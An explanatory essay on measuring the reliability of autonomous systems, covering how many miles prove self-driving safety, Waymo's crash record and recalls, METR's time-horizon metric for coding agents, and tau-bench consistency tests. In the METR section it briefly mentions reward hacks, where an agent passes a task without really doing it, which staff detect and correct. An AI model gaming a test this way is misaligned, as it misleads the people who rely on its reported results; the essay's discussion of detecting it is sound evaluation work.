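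Even good self-driving cars will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure their death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence. If deaths occur independently, a count of x deaths has a standard deviation of about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. For that fraction to be 20%, x must be (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

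Showing that the cars are better than people is harder still. Suppose their true death rate λ is 20% below the human rate H. An estimate of λ from n miles has a standard error of √(λ/n), and at 95% confidence the gap between H and λ has to be at least 1.645 standard errors. This gives

n = λ (1.645 / (H − λ))²,

or about 5 billion miles. Even then the cars would have only an even chance of passing, because luck makes their measured rate higher than their true rate about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% means replacing 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, and the answer becomes 11 billion miles. Because the formula squares the gap, small improvements need enormous mileages. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

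Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need fewer miles:

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no worse than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
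| To show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would need other evidence too, such as simulations and tests of particular scenarios.

Aircraft software engineers had already run into this problem. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1991 that nobody could establish by testing that life-critical software meets the usual aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the success-run formula, establishing this would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for one copy of the system. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. Having several teams write the program separately and taking a vote of the versions' outputs doesn't avoid the problem, because someone would have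 to show that the versions fail independently, which takes just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what to expect from a system that has not yet failed. If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, a system that has run for a time t without failing has a probability of t/(t + s) of running for a further time s without failing. That probability is one half when s equals t. By this reasoning, a fleet that had driven 275 million miles without a death would have only an even chance of driving the next 275 million without one.

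Cars have an easier safety target than aircraft. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, human driving results in about one death per 3.7 million hours, and the aviation target is roughly 270 times stricter. A large enough fleet can therefore collect useful evidence about deaths, but only after people have started riding in it.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

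The percentages and differences Waymo publishes (841 and 55 fewer crashes) imply that its cars were in about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for the human benchmark. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the figures are about 3 and 58. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, even though three is a small number. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be an 85% reduction.

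Waymo takes its own crash counts from the reports it must file under federal rules, and includes crashes that someone else caused. For human drivers, it starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't make it for serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

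The comparison also depends on counting crashes the same way for Waymo and for human drivers. If two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company that knows only about its own cars measures the second rate, so Waymo counts crashed vehicles for the human drivers too.

These choices greatly affect the percentage reduction, so readers need to know which benchmark was used. Waymo's cars were in 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles. That is 82% below the benchmark of 377, but only 13% below the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock give for the whole country. The national figure is a bad comparison for Waymo because it includes easy freeway miles, omits unreported injuries and counts injured people rather than crashed vehicles.

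### Reaching the mileage without passing the test

Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million miles in early July 2026. Its total also exceeds every figure in the table's injury and crash columns, which is why its result for injuries is convincing. But driving 275 million miles doesn't by itself meet RAND's standard for deaths.

The 275 million miles have to be free of deaths. Waymo's main results combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't compare fatal crashes separately. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not to blame, but the human death rate also includes people killed in cars stopped at a red light. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

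At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet as deadly as the average driver would have one death or none about 20% of the time, so a low count would be only weak evidence that Waymo is safer. Waymo's large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but that is an inference from one kind of crash to another.

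Kalra and Paddock also meant their figures for cars that can drive wherever people can, which SAE International calls Level 5. They noted that other cars would need a different human benchmark. Waymo's five areas have no appreciable snowfall, and its comparison leaves out freeways.

### An outside check, and the critics

For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, reviewed crash reports that self-driving companies had filed between 2021 and 2024. Researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, which left 736 crashes. They kept only the 22% that they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

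TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Their overall crash rate was 68% lower, and their injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's figure for injury crashes.

The results for individual cities agree less closely. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Both could be right, since the studies cover different years and kinds of crash, but the human crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times the one it uses for Phoenix. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

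IIHS had to rely on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies publish none, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, quoted by Waymo (2026), thinks the company now drives enough miles to compare crash rates directly, and finds the consistency between cities reassuring. However, Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update or change in the surroundings may make earlier miles irrelevant. He also notes that human crash rates vary so much with circumstances that companies can choose one that makes their cars look good. Quartz (2026) adds analysts' objection that the cars drive only on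 urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

The average driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those drivers drive. Its current comparison is the right one for estimating what happens when its cars replace existing traffic, but it is less useful to a careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo.

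### Buses, floods and roadworks

Crash statistics have a different limitation, which has nothing to do with the benchmark. They don't register dangerous behaviour until somebody gets hit.

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to pick up or drop off children. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses but then drove on while the lights were still flashing. *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (Khanna, 2025) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes.

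Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its cars are designed not to block priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way.

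Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and issued a formal recall in December, which required no further work on them. No car had hit anyone. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo said the update made its cars better than human drivers at these stops, and that the company refused the Austin school district's request to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The district reported five more incidents in November.

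NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin one morning in January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

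According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. That doesn't show that the fix made matters worse or even that it had no effect, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while nearly a year had passed since the update. Comparing the two periods, or checking Waymo's claim about human drivers, requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met as well as how many they passed. But the incidents after the update are enough to refute the claim that the cars now stop for every school bus.

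On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, although it didn't yet have a permanent fix. As an interim measure, it narrowed the cars' operational design domain by barring them from places and weather conditions where they were likely to meet a flooded fast road. This can be a sensible precaution, but it works only if Waymo can predict the conditions it has excluded. Later that month, several Waymos met floodwater in Atlanta and one had to be recovered, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

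The same spring, Waymo's cars began driving into roadworks on freeways. One drove past signs saying the ramp was closed in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo suspended freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars in June and returned to freeways on 25 June with new software, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) it filed with NHTSA.

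On 5 November three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and paused freeway driving in its other markets.

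Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November, over closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person is directing traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they applied to the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

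### One driver in thousands of cars

Waymo told FOX Business in May that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they made about 380,000 passes in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. Waymo's filing for the June recall, submitted on 2 July, lists 13 times in that period when a car wrongly entered a construction zone, which gives a success rate of about 99.997%.

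But twelve of the thirteen happened on two days. If the entries had been independent and equally likely on any day, the chance of seven or more falling on the same day would be about three in a million. They weren't independent, because the cars run the same software. When one car misreads a row of cones, the next car to arrive will probably misread it too. Human drivers also make mistakes at roadworks, but they don't all make the same ones.

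Correlated failures undermine the arithmetic behind every mileage figure in this section. A fleet of 3,000 cars might average three serious failures a year. If each car fails independently, with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, the fleet has only a 5% chance of getting through a year without a failure, so a clean year is good evidence that the true rate is lower. If there is instead a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a software fault that makes all 3,000 cars fail, the average is still three a year, but the fleet has a 98% chance of going 20 years without a failure, and its owner could record billions of clean miles while learning almost nothing about the danger.

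For faults introduced by software updates, the number of updates is a better count of trials than the number of miles driven. The feature that avoids blocking buses had been in the cars before August 2025 without causing the school-bus fault, so miles driven under the earlier software were no evidence of how cars running the new release would behave around a stopped bus. If a company has issued 50 updates without a serious fault, and the next update is much like those, the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of about 6% on the chance that it introduces one, however many miles the cars have driven.

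Shared software also has a large advantage, which is that a fix can reach every car. Waymo updated its whole fleet within two weeks of starting to release the school-bus fix, and there is no comparable way to correct the human drivers who passed the bus in Austin. The later incidents show only that an update to every car doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

### Fewer injuries or no predictable failures

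Supporters of deployment point to the total harm prevented. Waymo estimates that at four million miles a week, its cars prevent about thirteen injury crashes a week, and one crash involving serious injury or death every eight days. If so, taking them off the road for a month would lead to three or four more of these serious crashes. Nobody can identify the people who would be hurt, but they are as real as the children getting off the bus.

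The estimate assumes that each mile a Waymo drives replaces a mile that a person would have driven, which isn't quite true. Robotaxis drive empty between passengers, and some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home. But this doesn't undermine the argument, because by Waymo's figures, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before they caused as many injury crashes as the human drivers would have.

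An average injury rate doesn't show who bears the risk. A fleet could halve injuries overall while increasing them among road workers, who would have good reason to object. Koopman also warns about risk that moves from one group to another, and about negligent driving that a good average conceals. The law already holds human drivers responsible for individual violations whatever their overall record, so a driver who passes a stopped school bus can be fined even after twenty years without an accident.

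A regulator can demand competence in each foreseeable situation without demanding perfection. School buses, floods and roadworks are ordinary parts of driving, and a company can list them before it sells any rides. The demand becomes unreasonable if it covers every odd event anyone can think of, since no human driver would meet that standard either.

Waymo's crash data are good evidence that its cars hurt far fewer people per mile than the present traffic on the same cities' surface streets. The comparison leaves out freeways, so California can't use it to judge whether the cars are safe around freeway roadworks. Waymo says the crash figures aren't meant to settle whether the cars are "safe enough". It makes that judgement before each release, using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

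The incidents prove that the cars sometimes fail in situations that any driver should expect, but we can't work out how often without a count of all the times the cars met those situations. The lack of collisions doesn't show that the failures were harmless, either. Waymo's July filing and California's account together list sixteen entries into freeway construction zones. Even if all sixteen were independent and ended without a collision, the chance of a collision each time could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

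California's response fits both kinds of evidence fairly well. It barred the cars from freeways, where they had repeatedly failed and Waymo had published no comparable safety record, but let them keep driving on surface streets, where their record is strong. Austin's request that Waymo avoid schools at certain hours was similarly narrow. Waymo's refusal is harder to defend now that incidents have continued for a year, although the human drivers who would have replaced its cars don't reliably stop for school buses either.

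To get back on California's freeways, Waymo has to show the department that it has fixed the problem. More miles without an incident would be weak evidence, because after the June update its cars drove on freeways for more than four months before the entries near Burlingame. A better test would be to build lane closures on a private track, with missing signs and badly spaced cones, and try to make the car fail.

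## Coding agents: what a time horizon of several hours does and does not say

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures coding agents in hours of human work. In December 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The figure does not mean that the model can work alone for five hours, or that it can do anything a programmer gets done in an afternoon.

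### Timing people, then testing agents

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools the agents will have. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt affects less than it would the ordinary mean. If METR has no reliable time for a task, it uses an estimate. The suite behind its figures for early 2026 had about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours.

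Each agent then attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or fail. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff also look for reward hacks, in which an agent passes without really doing the task, and correct the scores.

Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results. If t is the length of a task for humans, the agent's predicted chance of success is

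P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which the chance of success is p gives

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h and the 99% horizon is about a hundredth of it. An agent with a four-hour horizon would complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time and tasks of about two and a half minutes 99% of the time. If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth of h and the 99% horizon is less than a two-thousandth.

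The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on very short tasks affect the estimate for long ones. METR demonstrated this by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon rose, as expected with better results, almost doubling to over two hours.

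### Twelve hours, or perhaps five, or sixty-six

In early 2026, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval for the 50% figure as 5.3 to 66 hours, and writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the specific number literally. The interval for Opus 4.5 was also wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the two overlap a great deal.

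A few tasks can have a large effect on the estimated time horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning problems that the model did unusually well on. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

The human times are uncertain too. METR found that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's estimates fall within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the longest times in the list are probably overestimates. METR's very tentative correction for this would cut the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by another 25% to 40%.

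By then the suite was becoming too easy. When METR introduced this version, it already warned that the suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). In May 2026, on the day it added a result for Claude Mythos Preview, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so if an agent passes most of the long ones, there is little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

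In November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that it includes much longer tasks, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, and if they are as noisy as the earlier ones, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take a person ten. Faisal doesn't give a success rate for the week-long tasks, so the model could fail half of them and the claim that it "can" finish them would still be true.

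The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every task takes humans half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. The trend would be wrong if the errors were concentrated in the long tasks, which is possible because most of those tasks have no timed human attempts.

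Equal multiples of task length also don't necessarily mean equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for the AIs than tasks of two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

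### The half-life model

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks. Suppose an agent runs a constant risk of failing for each minute of a task's length, as measured in human time. Success then decays as a radioactive substance does, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

Errors compound with each minute of a task, as they do with each move in a long puzzle solution. An agent with a half-life of four hours succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and 12.5% of twelve-hour tasks. The p-horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p, is h × log₂(1/p), where h is the half-life. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

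Ord's model has no β to adjust, so a single extra measurement can test it. If Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon should be about a third of that, or 3 hours 50 minutes. On METR's curve it is 1 hour 10 minutes. Those failures on very short tasks cause part of the gap. In METR's altered data, where Opus 4.6 passed all of the very short tasks, the 80% horizon is nearly a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is much closer to the model's prediction.

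A rival model lets the risk change with length. The Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, is

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The Weibull model with k = 1 is Ord's model. If k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute is highest at the start and falls as the task goes on. METR's Weibull fit for Opus 4.6 implies that k is about 0.5, so the risk per minute four hours into a task would be about half what it was after one hour.

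A k below 1 could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because most of its fatal mistakes, such as misunderstanding the request, come early. But k can also be below 1 when the risk within each task is constant, if some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, it would succeed on 28% of four-hour tasks. With the mixture it succeeds on 45%, because it still completes 84% of the four-hour tasks that have the longer half-life.

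METR compared the curves by hiding one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting how each model would do on it. A logistic curve with the same β for every model predicted best, and METR's standard curve and the Weibull curve did about equally well. The table shows what each curve implies for Opus 4.6, though the 99% column is entirely extrapolated.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
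|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Same β for every model | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Weibull, with k about 0.5 | 11 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Constant risk, matched to METR's 50% horizon | 12 hours | 3 hours 50 minutes | 10 minutes |

The 50% horizons are within a factor of 1.5 of each other, while the longest 99% horizon is about 80 times the shortest. Someone who needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 can therefore learn almost nothing from its 50% horizon. The falling-risk curve gives the shortest horizons of the four at high reliability, but a higher chance of success on very long tasks than Ord's constant-risk curve. At four times the 50% horizon, the chance of success is 25% with falling risk and 6% with constant risk.

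### What METR's researchers say it doesn't mean

A METR article by one of the main contributors to the original paper lists the misreadings they meet most often. The first is that a time horizon is how long an AI can work independently, when it actually measures how much human labour a task takes. Agents usually finish much faster than people do, so an agent with a five-hour horizon might never have run for five hours.

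Even on METR's own suite, an agent with a 50% time horizon of five hours fails half of the five-hour tasks and some shorter ones, so the horizon does not mean that people can delegate every task under five hours. People can easily leave out the success rate when they summarise the method. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the figure as based on "the longest task that the model can complete", which sounds like a guarantee for every task up to that length. Taken literally, it is closer to an existential claim, because one success on a 20-hour task would be enough to justify a figure of 20 hours.

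A 50% success rate could mean success on half the attempts at every task, or on every attempt at half the tasks. METR says the actual pattern is in between. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, passed every attempt on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Even saying that a model passed "every attempt" is a modest claim, since it covers only a few attempts. By the success-run formula, eight passes out of eight support a success rate of at least 69%, at 95% confidence. GPT-5 might fail one time in five on some of the tasks that it passed on every attempt.

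A task also counts as long only if people can't easily divide it up. By METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. By this standard, the million-move Tower of Hanoi is a poor example of a long task, at least for a system that already has the procedure.

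### Whose five hours?

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can score the results. Claims about a horizon apply only to tasks like these. A "five-hour task" is one that takes a skilled newcomer five hours. Somebody who already knows the codebase might need much less time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a working day.

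Time horizons differ enormously between domains. When METR applied the same method to tasks that involve viewing and clicking on a screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models had poor visual perception. METR's list of misreadings puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. The list's METR author had expected price to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and doesn't know why it wasn't.

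Choosing tasks that a program can score probably overstates the models' ability, because developers train them on tasks like these. METR's original paper found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and later work found that they scored substantially lower when people judged an agent's whole output instead of running automatic tests. According to Faisal, METR asked models in the November update to design AI evaluations that its staff could use. The staff judged none of the results good enough, although Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models tried real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and none met its standard for an employee.

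Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the largest claim about this gap, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. He calculates that the 80% horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine and six hours. Naam concludes that the chart is badly misleading about what AI can do now.

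Both sets of horizons in his comparison are open to doubt. He estimated the long ones, which METR hadn't measured, from the models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities. Critics have suggested that some of the employees' tasks, which gave the short ones, were impossible, and an 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to impossible tasks. If 15% of requests at every length fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. These failures alone would cut the measured 80% horizon to a tenth of its length with β = 0.6, and to a quarter with β = 1. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, no agent would have an 80% horizon.

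For a manager deciding what to hand over, though, a request that fails because of a missing password still counts as a failure. Naam's figures may be a good measure of what happens when people at those companies ask the models for help, even if they are a poor measure of what the models can do.

People often share METR's chart without mentioning these limits. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that those who post it tend to imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. A time horizon measured on self-contained software tasks is some evidence about that, but such tasks don't involve dealing with colleagues or finding out what a client wants.

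### Which success rate should count?

METR chose a 50% success rate partly because it is the easiest to measure. Near that rate, successes and failures are both common, so a moderate number of tasks is enough to locate the 50% point. That is a good reason for a researcher tracking progress to use it, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to use an agent.

Some work needs a success rate far above 50%. The METR author writes that some critical, hard-to-check tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%. On METR's standard curve, the 98% time horizon of Opus 4.6 was about one minute.

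Failures do less harm in most programming, because a team can test a patch before using it. Suppose a person would take T hours to do a task, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If the person does the job from scratch whenever the agent fails, the expected human time is c + (1 − p)T, so the agent saves time if c is less than pT. On a five-hour task with a 50% success rate, checking must take less than two and a half hours. It would for many patches, so a 50% time horizon can be commercially useful.

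The formula assumes that the check catches every bad patch. If the agent succeeds 50% of the time and reviewers miss a tenth of its bad patches, one in 20 of the patches it writes will be faulty but approved.

Retrying helps less than the average success rate would imply. If each attempt by GPT-5 at any two-hour task had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success on 97% of tasks. In METR's split, GPT-5 always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. If each attempt at a task in the mixed third has an independent 50% chance, five attempts would produce at least one success on only about 66% of all tasks. Extra attempts are wasted on the third it never gets right, so a user would do better to identify those tasks and give them to someone else.

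A 99% horizon would satisfy people who need high reliability, but METR says it can't measure one with anything like its present suite. It would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, which is also the number of trials without a failure that the 3/n rule requires for a 1% failure rate. Almost all of the tasks would have to be flawless. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% ones, which is plausible but doesn't establish how long they are.

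### Comparing the agent with people on the same tasks

People fail at tasks too, so a 50% success rate might be respectable on a difficult eight-hour problem. METR cites research suggesting that people make a mistake on about one trivial task in every 100 or 200. It therefore seems unreasonable to demand 99% reliability on the hardest tasks, since that is roughly what people achieve on the easiest ones.

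A human-relative horizon avoids choosing a fixed rate. It fits one curve to the agent's results and another to people's, and takes the task length at which the two cross. Up to that length, the agent succeeds at least as often as the people do. If both curves have METR's form, with h_A and β_A for the agent and h_H and β_H for humans, they cross at the length t* given by

ln t* = (β_A ln h_A − β_H ln h_H) / (β_A − β_H).

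Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours and a β of 0.8, while the people METR hired have a 50% horizon of three hours and a β of 0.5. The two curves cross at 11.7 hours, so the agent's human-relative horizon is more than twice its ordinary one, even though both succeed only about a third of the time on tasks of that length. If METR hired better people, with a 50% horizon of six hours and the same β of 0.5, the human-relative horizon would fall to 3.7 hours without any change in the agent.

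The drop in t* is larger when the curves are closer to parallel. Doubling h_H divides t* by 2^(β_H/(β_A − β_H)), which is about 3 in this example. If the agent's β were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the divisor would be 32. Because t* can shrink thirtyfold depending on who is recruited for the human comparison group, it is not yet a sound basis for calling an agent "human-level".

The existing human data are a weak basis for such a curve. METR collected them to find out how long tasks take, and the people it hired often failed for reasons that had little to do with how hard the task was. Counting all of these failures would make humans look less capable than they are and agents look better by comparison. METR also says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it timed. Hiring them would shorten the measured time for every task and raise the human success rate.

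People's failed attempts matter even for the ordinary horizon, because METR leaves them out when it calculates how long a task takes. If one person finishes in four hours and another gives up after nine, METR records four. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A fair comparison would need people who are paid to finish, who know the codebase as well as a real employee would, and who attempt each task often enough to give a success rate. This would be very expensive for tasks that take a week.

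## Customer-service and general agents: doing the same task every time

Like the two bug-fixing agents, two customer-service agents can both score 90% even if one always solves the same 90% of tasks and the other has a 90% chance of solving each task on any attempt. If a tester runs every task ten times, the first agent will solve 90% of the tasks all ten times, but the second will solve only about 35% of them every time.

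A business needs to know which of the two agents it has bought, because they need different precautions. With the first, it can find out which requests go wrong, perhaps those that involve two separate orders, and send them to a person. The second can fail on any request, including one it handled correctly yesterday.

### Eight conversations about the same order

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) can separate typical from worst-case competence. A language model plays a customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see. For example, one customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money. The agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing orders. The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

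Each set of instructions has only one correct outcome under the policy, so a program can grade the agent by comparing the shop's final database with the correct one. The program also checks that the agent told the customer any figures she needed. The simulated customer phrases things differently in each run, so repeated runs test whether the agent can handle the same request in different conversations.

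OpenAI's GPT-4o did best of the twelve models, solving 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. But its pass^8 in retail, the chance of solving a task on all eight attempts, was below 25%. That figure would have been 61% if GPT-4o had always solved the same tasks, and about 2% if it had had a 61% chance on every task. So it was between the two agents in the example, because it could nearly always do some tasks but did many others only sometimes.

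In one typical failure, a customer wanted to exchange "a couple of items". The policy allowed one exchange per order and told agents to collect all the items first. GPT-4o exchanged one item immediately, which made it impossible to exchange the other. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its retail score fell by only about four points, which suggests it had mostly been relying on common sense. Its score fell by 22 points in the airline tasks, where the rules about baggage and fares are more arbitrary.

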